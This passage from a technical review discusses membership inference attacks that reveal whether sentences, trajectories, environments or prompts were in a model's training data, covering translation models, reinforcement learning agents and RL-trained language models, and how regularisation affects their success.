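Song and Shmatikov conclude that an audit can succeed against a model that has not overfitted in the conventional sense, even after 30 epochs of training. The model had 50% dropout on all its hidden layers. However, whether it had overfitted depends on the measure, because the gap between training and unseen text was small in accuracy but not negligible in loss. Its perplexity, which is low when a model gives the correct words high probabilities, was 6.36 on training text and 10.28 on unseen text. These figures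 correspond to typical probabilities of about 16% and 10% for the correct word.

The auditor also needed few queries. Sentences with relatively rare words gave an almost perfect AUC after eight queries, and every performance measure exceeded 0.9 after 32. But when half of the sentences the auditor had for a speaker were not in the training data, recall fell almost to zero. The AUC remained high because the scores still separated members from non-members, but the classifier's threshold was no longer right for those scores.

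Larger training sets may make such audits harder. Song and Shmatikov also audited a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments. The audit was about 95% accurate with fewer than 1,000 users in the training data, but less than 70% accurate with 10,000. They did not repeat this test for translation, where commercial systems may train on millions of sentences.

### Testing one sentence at a time

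Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, studied a much harder case for the attacker, who sees only the translated text and must decide about a single sentence. Their experiment has three parties: Alice, who provides the translation service; Bob, who attacks it; and Carol, a neutral referee. It runs as follows:

1. Carol gathers German–English sentence pairs from five collections and sets aside 5,000 pairs from each as non-members.
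2. Alice trains the target model on about 10.1 million other pairs, from which Carol selects 5,000 per collection as test members.
3. Carol gives Bob about 5.6 million of Alice's training pairs. These exclude the test members and all of ParaCrawl, a collection of web text that represents Alice's private data.
4. Bob trains ten shadow models and uses their translations to build an attack model.
5. Bob submits each test sentence to Alice's model once, compares its translation with the reference and answers "in" or "out".

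Bob's shadow data overlapped heavily with Alice's training data, which favoured him. His shadow models were also fairly similar in quality to Alice's target model, with a mean BLEU score of 38.6 on a standard test, compared with 42.6 for hers.

Bob gives the attack model the shares of one- to four-word sequences that match the reference, along with a sentence-level BLEU score. This score needs smoothing because a sentence with no matching four-word sequence would otherwise score zero. An unusually close match with the reference may mean that the model has memorised it.

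None of the five types of classifier worked. Their accuracy on Alice's model ranged from 49.9% to 50.4%. On a balanced set of 50,000 sentences, random guessing would typically score within about 0.2 percentage points of 50%, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from chance.

The same classifiers were 50.0% to 51.1% accurate on translations from Bob's held-out shadow models, so the problem was not a mismatch between Alice's model and Bob's imitations. Most could not separate members from non-members even in their training data. Bob then added the score that Alice's model gave its own translation, but accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 50.4%. A tool that estimates translation quality did not help either, and BERT, a pretrained language model that compared the two English sentences directly, was 50.0% accurate.

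This is good evidence that a single translation reveals little to an attacker who compares it with the reference. It does not show that the model's probabilities are safe to reveal, because Bob never sees the probability that Alice's model assigns to the reference translation, which training directly increases.

### Unfamiliar text and groups of sentences

The attack seemed to do much better on text from collections that were in neither Alice's nor Bob's data. Hisamoto and colleagues tested 5,000 sentences from each of four such collections. The table compares these with ParaCrawl, which Alice used but Bob did not.

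| Source of test sentences | Decision tree | Neural network | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaCrawl | 50.3% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| European Medicines Agency documents | 67.2% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Koran | 94.1% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Film and television subtitles | 80.2% | 84.8% | 100% |
| TED talks | 67.1% | 85.0% | 100% |

The unfamiliar collections contain only non-members, so each percentage is the share of sentences that the classifier labelled "out". The perceptron, a simple linear classifier, scored 100% because it labelled every sentence "out", including all the members. The other two may have recognised that the model translates unfamiliar text differently, but the experiment gives no evidence that they could identify a member from one of these sources.

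The same problem affects the results on words that never occurred in a shadow model's training data. On Bob's own test sentences with such a word in the source, the decision tree was 73.9% accurate and the neural network 89.0%. These sentences were also all non-members, because every word in a member sentence occurs in the training data. Song and Shmatikov's finding about rare words is stronger because it compares rare words in members' text with those in non-members' text.

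The attacker had a more realistic chance of inferring membership for groups of sentences than for single sentences. Hisamoto and colleagues built each group from either 500 members or 500 non-members and trained classifiers on the distribution of BLEU scores within each group. The classifiers were between 62.5% and 70.0% accurate on held-out shadow models.

On Alice's model, the five classifiers at first labelled almost every group "in", because her translations had higher BLEU scores than those of the shadow models. Subtracting the average difference in BLEU raised the decision tree's accuracy from 52% to 61% and the perceptron's from 50% to 59%, but the other three stayed between 50% and 52%. Alice's test sentences make only 100 groups of 500, so chance alone could move the accuracy by about five points. The result on the shadow models is therefore better evidence than the 61% on Alice's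 model that groups of sentences reveal membership.

Several differences could explain why the results of this attack differ from those of Song and Shmatikov's audit. Their auditor saw word rankings and combined many sentences from one speaker, and the target model had trained on perhaps 35,000 sentences. Bob saw only finished translations, from a model trained on over ten million sentences. No experiment changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. But Bob did better with groups of sentences, which suggests that combining sentences explains part of the difference.

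### Sentences and documents

An attacker who can calculate the model's loss on a reference translation can use the simpler loss-threshold attack. In *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024) ran this attack against mLongT5, a multilingual language model. They had fine-tuned it for translation by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They compared models fine-tuned on separate sentences with models fine-tuned on whole documents, and attacked both with single sentences.

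On German–English customer-support conversations, the attacker's advantage was about half as large against the document models as against the sentence model. On Japanese–English business dialogues, the advantage was only 0.03 lower against a document model that had first trained on public translation data than against the sentence model. On proceedings of the European Parliament, where the sentence model trained on 1.45 million pairs, the attacker had a small advantage against the sentence model and none against the document model.

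Training on documents may protect individual sentences less than these results suggest. The attacker used the sentence model's average training loss as the threshold throughout, which may not suit a document model. An attacker who chose a separate threshold for that model, or submitted whole documents, could plausibly do better.

Vu and colleagues also counted the names and other personal details in the members that the attack correctly identified. In the customer-support data, these made up about 80% of the personal details in the tested training sentences for the sentence model and less than 25% for the document models. An attacker could use these results to link people's sentences to the training set, but would already have the text, so the model wouldn't be revealing the details.

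### Attacks on fine-tuned language models

Recent attacks on language models target tokens much more precisely than earlier attacks did. A common approach is to compare the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from. If fine-tuning greatly raised the probability of a token in a sentence, that sentence may have been in the fine-tuning data.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that looks only at tokens the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly. For example, if the correct word is "amoxicillin", fine-tuning might raise its probability from 0.1% to 5% while another drug remains the model's first choice. The logarithm of the probability rises by 3.9, but this adds only 0.13 to the average over a 30-token sentence, so an attack that averages over all tokens may miss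 it. The attack in the paper doesn't require training any shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 14.0% of members, compared with 1.8% for earlier work.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) also focuses on tokens to which the model gives low probabilities, and reports improvements over seven earlier attacks on four datasets of medical and general text. Both attacks are consistent with Song and Shmatikov's observation that membership shows most clearly in rare words that the model still doesn't rank first.

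Attackers can also learn the decision rule from other fine-tuned models. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, train an attack model on sequences of per-token statistics. The training examples come from models that the researchers fine-tuned, so they know which texts are members. This resembles the use of shadow models, except that the fine-tuned models need not imitate the target. An attack model trained only on natural-language text reached an AUC of 0.865 on computer code. Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, found that adapting attacks to sequences improved audits of memorisation without additional computation.

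The pretrained model can be essential for attacking a fine-tuned one. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacks diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel rather than writing from left to right. The method masks the tokens the model is least confident about and compares how well the fine-tuned and pretrained models restore them. Its average AUC was 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream, compared with 0.609 and 0.638 for a version that used only the fine-tuned model.

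These methods could probably be adapted to translation, since a translation model also assigns a probability to each token of a reference translation. The attacker would need those probabilities and, for most of the methods, the pretrained model. None of the results above comes from a translation task, so they do not contradict Bob's failure to identify single sentences from their translations. But an attacker with only a model's output text can sometimes succeed. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, report significant success in inferring fine-tuning data from a language model's synthetic text, without querying the model.

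### Was regularisation strength varied?

Dropout, label smoothing and early stopping are routine in translation, but the translation studies above did not test how they affect attack accuracy. Song and Shmatikov fixed dropout at 50% and training at 30 epochs for their target models. Alice's model used dropout and stopped training after five consecutive validation checks without an improvement in perplexity. Bob's shadow models used label smoothing of 0.1 and a similar stopping rule. Vu and colleagues varied the strength of differential privacy, but not dropout, weight decay or the number of epochs.

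We therefore cannot tell how much Alice's regularisation contributed to Bob's failure. He might have done just as badly against an unregularised model, given the size of the training set and how little he could see. The effect of label smoothing is especially hard to predict. It helped some attackers who saw an image classifier's full confidence vector, but Bob never saw the probabilities that label smoothing alters.

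According to a 2026 thesis from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, earlier research on fine-tuned language models in general almost always measured vulnerability only after fine-tuning had finished. The thesis tracks vulnerability across training epochs instead. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that attacks exploit the fall in loss during fine-tuning. This is a reason to expect that training for fewer epochs would reduce vulnerability, but the finding does not measure the effect of early stopping on translation models.

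Stronger regularisation could also make translations worse. *Memorisation Cartography* (2023) mapped how strongly translation models memorised five million examples in five language pairs. Examples with high counterfactual memorisation, which a model handles much better when they are in its training data, contributed most to the model's performance. Attacks that compare models trained with and without a record should also work best on these examples, so a regulariser that suppressed the membership signal might also suppress some of what the model learns from its most useful examples.

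## How is membership inferred from a deep reinforcement learning agent?

Classifiers and translation models learn from inputs paired with known answers, whereas a reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy with a neural network.

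A simulated robot learning to hop, for example, observes the positions and speeds of its joints, chooses how much force to apply to them, and earns reward for moving forward. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the robot falls or runs out of time. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

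### What counts as a member?

An agent that learns online produces its own training data by acting. It stores recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from that buffer while its policy keeps changing. An offline agent learns only from a fixed collection of trajectories that people or another policy recorded earlier, which is much more like an ordinary training set.

The meaning of membership depends on what the attacker wants to learn:

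| Possible member | Example of what an attack could reveal |
|---|---|
| Training environment | Which building a delivery robot learned to navigate |
| Single trajectory | Whether a recorded drive helped to train a car |
| Collection of trajectories | Whether a chatbot trained on one user's conversations |
| Prompt | Whether a language model practised on a private set of exam questions |

In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that membership of a single data point does not apply to online learning, because the agent collects its data during training. Membership can still be defined in principle, since each step in the replay buffer is a definite record. But outsiders rarely have a copy of that record to test. The record also may not concern any particular person, and the environment is often more sensitive than the record.

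### Recovering the training environment

Pan and colleagues noticed that an agent trained to cross a small grid followed the same route after they removed all the obstacles inside the grid. The agent had memorised its map, so its behaviour revealed where the obstacles had been.

They then tried to reconstruct 20 floor plans, each seven cells by seven, from the policies of robots trained on them. The attacker could query the policy but not see its parameters, and knew the reward rule and some basic facts about the plans, such as that walls were one cell thick. The attack used a genetic algorithm:

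1. Generate random floor plans that fit the known facts.
2. Train a policy on each plan and count the states in which it acts like the target.
3. Keep the best plans, and make new ones by splicing pairs of high-scoring plans and changing a few cells at random.
4. Repeat, then return the plan with the highest score.

When the target revealed only its chosen action, the attack correctly identified 89.6% of the cells as wall or free space. When the target revealed a probability for every action, the attack identified 95.8%, or about 47 of the 49 cells. Random search reached 61.3% and 68.6% in the same settings, so much of each plan was easy to guess.

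Their other attack is closer to membership inference. The attacker has a list of candidate environments, such as versions of the hopping robot with a heavier torso or more slippery joints, and wants to know which one the target trained in. The attacker trains shadow policies in every candidate environment, runs each policy in all of them, and records the mean and variance of its rewards. The attacker then trains a linear classifier to identify the training environment from these numbers. Pan and colleagues trained policies with 32 random seeds per environment, using eight to train the classifier and the rest to test it.

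| Task | Candidates | Chance | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 6 | 16.7% | 81.3% |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 6 | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Bipedal walker | 9 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Car racing | 5 | 20.0% | 94.3% |

The attacker cannot identify the training environment just by choosing the one in which the policy does best. A racing policy trained on a normal road did equally well on rough and very rough roads, and the attacker could tell which road it was trained on only from its pattern of scores across all five roads.

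These accuracies are not comparable with those of yes-or-no attacks, because the true environment was always among the candidates. A real attacker would also need a simulator of each candidate, and might have to consider that none was right. Pan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that policies able to cope with many environments would be harder to attack. The same reasoning links overfitting to membership inference in classifiers.

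### Single trajectories and collections

Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked offline agents, for which a trajectory can be a member of the training data in the ordinary sense. Their target used batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. An offline agent cannot try an action to check its estimate, so BCQ restricts it to actions resembling those in its data and picks the one with the highest estimated return.

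The attacker sees only the trajectories that the trained agent produces. Unlike a translation, such a trajectory does not correspond to any one training record, because the whole training set shaped the policy behind it. The attack therefore works on pairs:

1. The attacker collects trajectories and trains a shadow agent on some of them.
2. The attacker runs the shadow agent and pairs each of its output trajectories with a collected trajectory that starts from the same state.
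3. The attacker labels the pair "in" if the collected trajectory was in the shadow agent's training data and "out" if it was not.
4. An attack model learns to distinguish the pairs from their actions alone, without the states or rewards.
5. The attacker pairs the trajectory under test with one from the target agent and gives the pair to the attack model.

In the individual attack, the attack model receives one pair. In the collective attack, it receives 50 pairs that are all "in" or all "out". The table shows the accuracy of both attacks for different limits on episode length, averaged over five runs.

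| Maximum steps | Hopper: individual | Hopper: collective | Half-cheetah: individual | Half-cheetah: collective | Ant: individual | Ant: collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 72% | 55% | 65% | 62% | 88% |
| 50 | 76% | 89% | 70% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
| 100 | 82% | 96% | 79% | 86% | 71% | 97% |
| 200 | 83% | 95% | 81% | 96% | 79% | 98% |
| 500 | 84% | 97% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

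The paper's abstract gives accuracies above 84% and 97% for the three tasks, but these are the best cases. The highest individual accuracy was 84% for the hopper, 81% for the half-cheetah and 79% for the four-legged ant. The hopper result had an error of 11 percentage points.

The collective attack did better than the individual one only when the collections were large enough. With episodes of up to 100 steps, it did worse for collections of up to five trajectories on the hopper, up to ten on the ant, and fewer than 25 on the half-cheetah. Gomrokchi and colleagues attribute this to using different networks for the two attacks. They consider the collective attack natural for a chatbot, where many conversations represent one person. Song and Shmatikov's audit of translation models similarly combined many sentences from one speaker.

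The researchers also used episode length to study the stage of learning. Agents allowed longer episodes earned higher returns and were easier to attack. The researchers argue that a policy closer to optimal has a more predictable relationship to its training data, but a longer episode also gives the attack model more actions to compare. Attacking one agent at several points during training would separate these explanations, but this experiment did not do that.

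Consecutive actions in a trajectory depend on one another. The replay buffer breaks up their order by training the agent on single steps drawn at random, which could hide that order from an attacker. To test whether order still mattered, Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the attack model on artificial trajectories of actions drawn at random from the whole collection. Attack accuracy dropped considerably in all three tasks. The attack must therefore have relied on the order of actions, which the trained policy reproduces despite the shuffling. Because the test disrupted only the attacker's data, it does not suggest a defence.

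BCQ complicates these attacks because the agent favours actions like those in its training data, and so learns to imitate the policy that collected the data. A fair test therefore needs members and non-members collected by the same policy, just as tests on classifiers and translation models need both to come from the same source.

An auditor may also be unable to run the agent in its environment. *TrajDeleter* (2024), which proposes a way to make offline agents forget chosen trajectories, instead checks membership using the agent's estimates of return. For each state in a trajectory, the auditor records the estimated return for the action the agent would choose, then compares these estimates with those from shadow agents trained on the trajectory. This avoids the environment but needs access to the agent's internal estimates, which Gomrokchi and colleagues' attacker did not have. *TrajDeleter*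 also describes an earlier tool, ORL-Auditor, that audits the datasets used to train offline agents. *PrivORL* (2025) defends against membership inference by generating synthetic trajectories under differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on any one record's influence.

### Regularisers that act on the policy

Developers can apply weight decay, dropout or early stopping to an agent's network as they would to a classifier. Reinforcement learning also has its own regularisation methods, which act on the policy's probabilities and which developers use mainly to keep training stable or to keep the agent exploring.

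Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how much the policy gains from changing in one round of training. In each round, the agent collects trajectories with its current policy, π_old, and then makes several adjustments to its parameters θ using those trajectories. For an action aₜ taken in state sₜ, the ratio

ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

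measures how much more likely the action has become during the round. Aₜ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Reinforcement-learning papers call Aₜ the advantage, which has nothing to do with an attacker's advantage. PPO maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε_clip, 1 + ε_clip) × Aₜ)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the stated range with the nearest end of the range. The clipping parameter, ε_clip, is often 0.2.

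Suppose ε_clip is 0.2, Aₜ is 2, and the old policy gave the action a probability of 0.40. If training has raised this to 0.44, ρₜ is 1.1 and both terms equal 2.2. The update is unclipped, so making the action more likely would still increase the objective. If training has raised the probability to 0.56, ρₜ is 1.4. The first term is 2.8, but the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. Raising the probability further would not increase the objective for this step.

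Clipping still lets the agent correct a mistake. If Aₜ is −2 and ρₜ is 1.4, the unclipped term is −2.8 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is −2.8, which the agent can raise by making the bad action less likely.

An L2 penalty pulls the parameters towards zero throughout training, whereas clipping limits change only relative to the policy at the start of each round. With ε_clip at 0.2, an action whose probability rose by the full 20% each round would go from 0.40 to 0.995 in five rounds. With ε_clip at 0.1, it would take about ten. An agent with a small clipping parameter can therefore still memorise its environment, but more slowly. If the number of rounds is fixed, the smaller value may leave the agent less thoroughly trained, and any privacy benefit would then resemble that of early stopping.

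A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty subtracts β × D_KL from the objective, where D_KL measures how far the policy is from a reference policy:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π_θ(a | s) × log(π_θ(a | s) ÷ π_ref(a | s))

Suppose the reference gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5, and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.37, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.037. If the reference is the policy from the previous round, the penalty restricts each update, much as clipping does. If the reference never changes, the penalty restricts the total distance the policy moves. The penalty is then closer to an L2 penalty, except that it measures changes in behaviour rather than the size of parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can have the same policy.

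An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions by adding a multiple of the entropy, −Σₐ π_θ(a | s) × log π_θ(a | s), to the objective. The policy above has an entropy of 0.33, while an even split would have the maximum of 0.69. The difference is 0.37, the same as the KL divergence, because an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference treats all actions equally. The bonus discourages overconfidence, as label smoothing does in a classifier, so its effect on an attacker could be just as hard to predict.

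Neither Pan and colleagues nor Gomrokchi and colleagues varied any of these settings. The evidence on the KL coefficient β comes from language models.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can learn by reinforcement on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The developer supplies only a prompt and a way to verify the result. The model writes several answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt:

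A = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The natural member here is the prompt, because there is no fixed answer for the model to memorise. Attacks that measure the probability the model assigns to a reference solution therefore fail. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on sets of problems that included 64 test members. After ordinary fine-tuning on the written solutions, a loss-based attack had an AUC of 0.661 after one epoch and 0.908 after two. After a matching amount of GRPO, its AUC was 0.494, about chance, because GRPO changed the loss on the reference solutions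 by the same amount for members and non-members.

The model's accuracy nevertheless rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on member problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 non-members. The resulting gap of 8.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9, so Dai and colleagues have evidence of a difference but only a rough estimate of its size.

Other researchers have also moved away from likelihood. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods performed close to random guessing, and reported AUC improvements of up to 30% for its own. According to Dai and colleagues, that method works because a model's reasoning tends to become more stable and less varied on problems it was trained on. An entropy bonus works against this tendency, so it might weaken the attack. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues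 (2026) look for traces in the model's internal layers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) offers a benchmark that covers several stages of language-model training, including a final stage of reinforcement learning.

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on changes in the model's behaviour. The auditor has the model's weights, the version from before reinforcement learning, and a program that checks answers. For each prompt, the auditor samples eight answers from each version and measures how much the accuracy and the model's probabilities changed. A classifier trained on prompts of known membership combines these measurements to predict whether the prompt was in the training data.

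The attack's AUC ranged from 0.713 to 0.835 against models with three and seven billion parameters, while none of 13 likelihood-based alternatives exceeded 0.645. It identified between 7.3% and 15.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The evaluation used only 508 prompts, so a single false positive would exceed that rate, and those percentages depend on a few extreme scores.

The attack worked only when the model had learned something from the prompt. On prompts that the model already answered perfectly before training, the AUC was between 0.485 and 0.551. On prompts where training changed the model's success rate, or where the model was still right only some of the time, the AUC was between 0.765 and 0.937. The attack performed near chance early in training and improved as the gap between rewards on training and held-out prompts widened. Training lasted 60 epochs, so a model that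 sees each prompt only once or twice may leak less.

Models trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, were more vulnerable to membership inference. DAPO has no KL penalty and lets the probability ratio rise to 1.28 but fall only to 0.8. These looser restrictions may explain some of the leakage, but DAPO also differs in how it selects prompts and scores long answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the DAPO models were more vulnerable because they learned more.

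They tested the KL penalty directly by raising β:

| Model and algorithm | β | Attack AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.001 | 0.712 | 7.3% | 64.8% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.01 | 0.672 | 0.3% | 59.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.1 | 0.649 | 0.6% | 52.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.001 | 0.749 | 8.4% | 82.3% |
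| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.01 | 0.728 | 12.1% | 77.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.1 | 0.729 | 12.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 billion parameters, DAPO | 0 | 0.834 | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, DAPO | 0.01 | 0.828 | 12.8% | 83.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, DAPO | 0.1 | 0.835 | 15.1% | 81.2% |

Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model was 42.2% accurate and the larger one 43.0%. The paper describes the accuracies as test results in one place and as training reward in another. They are closer to the training rewards reported elsewhere in the paper, so they may overstate how well the models handled new problems.

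A hundredfold increase in β barely changed the AUC for the larger GRPO model, and the share of members found at the low false-positive rate rose. The penalty had almost no effect on the DAPO model. Only the smaller GRPO model became clearly harder to attack. Liu and colleagues dismiss this as underfitting, because the model's accuracy had fallen nearly to where it started. That is too harsh for the middle setting, β = 0.01, where the model kept about three-quarters of its improvement while the share of members found fell from 7.3% to 0.3%. However, the AUC fell only from 0.712 to 0.672, and the share found at such a low false-positive rate is a noisy measure with so few prompts.

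The KL penalty may have so little effect because the attack also uses the model's gain in accuracy on each prompt. The penalty can keep the wording of answers close to the original model's while allowing more of them to be correct.

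## What happened when one study varied regularisation in all three tasks?

The attacks on translation models and simulated robots described above were tested with ordinary regularisers at fixed settings. In *On the Privacy Risks of Deploying Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yang, Gohari and Topcu (2023) varied regularisation in image classification, machine translation and deep reinforcement learning, using a feed-forward and a recurrent network for each task. In classification and translation, changing the strength of an L2 penalty had a large effect on attack accuracy against the feed-forward networks but only a small effect against the recurrent ones. In reinforcement learning, they varied the clipping parameter of PPO, and the recurrent agent remained easier to attack than the feed-forward one.

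The paper is mainly about whether a network's architecture affects how much it leaks. The results on regularisation fill only a few paragraphs and one set of plots, and they share the strengths and weaknesses of the larger comparison.

### Recurrent and feed-forward networks

In a feed-forward network, each unit affects only units in later layers, so information passes through the network once. In a recurrent network, some connections form loops. When such a network processes a sentence, it updates an internal state after each word and uses that state to process the next one, so its output can depend on all the words so far.

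The recurrent networks in this study use long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, which learn what to keep in the internal state and what to discard. A bidirectional LSTM processes a sequence forwards and backwards.

A transformer also processes sequences, but Yang and colleagues count it as feed-forward because it has no loops. It passes a limited window of text through a fixed series of layers. When it generates a translation, it does receive its own earlier words as input, but only as text, and anything outside the window has no effect on the output.

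Transformers have outperformed recurrent translation models since their introduction in 2017, so the feed-forward results are the relevant ones for most translation systems in use now.

### Three pairs of models

Where the table gives two values, the feed-forward model comes first. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

| | Image classification | Machine translation | Reinforcement learning |
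|---|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 photographs | Multi30K, 30,000 French–English sentence pairs | MiniGrid, a generator of floor maps |
| Feed-forward model | ResNet101, a convolutional network | Transformer | Small network with two hidden layers |
| Recurrent model | ReNet, which reads an image as a sequence | Bidirectional LSTM | Small network with four LSTM cells |
| Parameters | 42.68 million; 42.57 million | 3.23 million; 3.21 million | 5,335; 5,216 |
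| Learning rate | 0.001; 0.01 | 0.001; 0.001 | Software default for both |
| Possible member | A photograph | A sentence pair | A floor map |
| Regularisation setting | λ | λ | ε_clip |

Yang and colleagues tried to hold constant everything else that might affect leakage. Both models in a pair had the same training data, similar performance and nearly the same number of parameters, and the attacks on them used the same test records. The paper describes its transformer as the standard design and does not give its dimensions, but it must be a scaled-down version, because the original has tens of millions of parameters.

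In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent has to find its way through four rooms with closed doors to a green square. It sees only a small area around itself, so remembering what it has already seen can help. An agent that reaches the square on step t receives

reward = 1 − 0.9 × t ÷ 200

and an agent that has not arrived after 200 steps receives nothing. Both agents trained on 16 maps with PPO. The attacker wants to know whether a particular map was among them. For example, the new owner of a self-driving car might try to find out where the previous owner had been.

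### The attack and the labelling agent

The attacker trains shadow models on separate data, using the target's architecture, training algorithm and hyperparameters. The attacker can query the target without limit and sees its full confidence vectors. Few real attackers would have this much information, but Yang and colleagues wanted to compare architectures under the strongest attack they could get.

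Each query to a shadow model produces a record with three parts:

1. the confidence vector that the shadow model returned
2. the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class
3. the label "in" or "out".

The attack model learns to predict the third part from the first two. The second part lets it distinguish a confident wrong answer from a confident right one, which Kaya and colleagues' learned attack could not do.

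For translation, the attacker joins the confidence vectors for all the words into one long vector and does the same with the reference translation. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, a ten-word sentence would give 50,000 probabilities and another 50,000 zeros and ones.

Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to put in the second part, so Yang and colleagues use a "labelling agent", which they train to earn as much reward as possible on the map in question. Each time the attacker records the target's action probabilities, the labelling agent supplies its probabilities as the reference.

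Suppose the labelling agent reaches a junction and gives "turn left" a probability of 0.95, because it has learned that the exit is on the left. A target trained on the same map might give 0.90, while one that wasn't might give 0.50. In effect, the attacker is checking whether the target behaves like an agent trained on that map.

This takes less preparation than Pan and colleagues' attack, which required policies trained in every candidate environment. The attacker needs a labelling agent only for the map under test, but must still be able to simulate that map.

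### Recurrent models leaked more

Yang and colleagues trained the models for various numbers of epochs, up to 100, and built a new attack each time. The attack was consistently more accurate against the recurrent model in all three tasks. The difference shrank with longer training but remained after the models had stopped improving.

Hisamoto and colleagues could not tell from a model's finished translations whether a single sentence had been in its training data, but Yang and colleagues did better than chance using full probabilities. The extra information may not be the only reason, because Yang and colleagues' models were small and trained on at most 15,000 sentence pairs, compared with about ten million for the model in the Hisamoto study.

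The image result is surprising because ResNet101, the feed-forward model, had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than ReNet. By Bentley and colleagues' formula, the simple gap attack would therefore do better against ResNet101. If the learned attack nevertheless did worse against ResNet101, it may have missed some of the available leakage.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, argue more generally that relying only on neural-network attack models can severely underestimate the risk, and they recommend also running simpler attacks that do not need a neural network. Yang and colleagues used neural networks for all their attacks. Running the loss-threshold attack on the same models would have been a simple way to check whether ReNet really leaked more or was just easier to attack with a neural network.

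### Confidence on training data

To explain the difference, Yang and colleagues measured the average entropy of the models' predictions. Entropy is low when a model is confident, whether or not it is right.

The two models in each pair had about the same entropy on unseen data, but the recurrent model had lower entropy on training data, at least early in training. As training continued, the feed-forward model's entropy on its training data approached the recurrent model's, and the attacks' accuracies also moved closer together.

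For example, suppose a feed-forward classifier and a recurrent one, each with ten classes, both give their top class a probability of 0.90 on unseen photographs and divide the rest evenly. The entropy is then 0.54 for both. On members, the feed-forward classifier gives its top class 0.95, for an entropy of 0.31, and the recurrent one gives 0.99, for an entropy of 0.08. The entropy gap between members and non-members is 0.24 for the feed-forward classifier and 0.47 for the recurrent one, so an attacker can separate the two groups more easily with the recurrent classifier.

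Yang and colleagues also plotted each attack's answers against the target model's loss and entropy for each record. Although each attack was a five-layer neural network, it appeared to have learned something close to two simple cut-offs, labelling a record "member" when loss and entropy were both below some threshold.

This is good evidence about which signal the attack uses. It does not explain why recurrent networks produce more of that signal, because lower entropy on members is just another description of the difference the attack detects.

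Training speed could be part of the reason. ReNet's learning rate was ten times that of ResNet101, so it may have fitted its training photographs in fewer epochs. A comparison at the same epoch would then be between a nearly trained model and one that was still learning, and the difference would shrink as the slower model caught up, as Yang and colleagues found. But training speed cannot be the whole explanation, because the recurrent models stayed more exposed to attack after performance had levelled off, and the two translation models had the same learning rate.

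### Memory of early training data

The other explanation is about what a network retains. Yang and colleagues divided each training set into batches and trained the models on one batch after another, without returning to earlier ones. They then attacked each batch separately.

The attack on the feed-forward models worked for recent batches, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50% for older ones because later training had hidden whether earlier records were members. The attack on the recurrent models stayed above chance even for the earliest batches.

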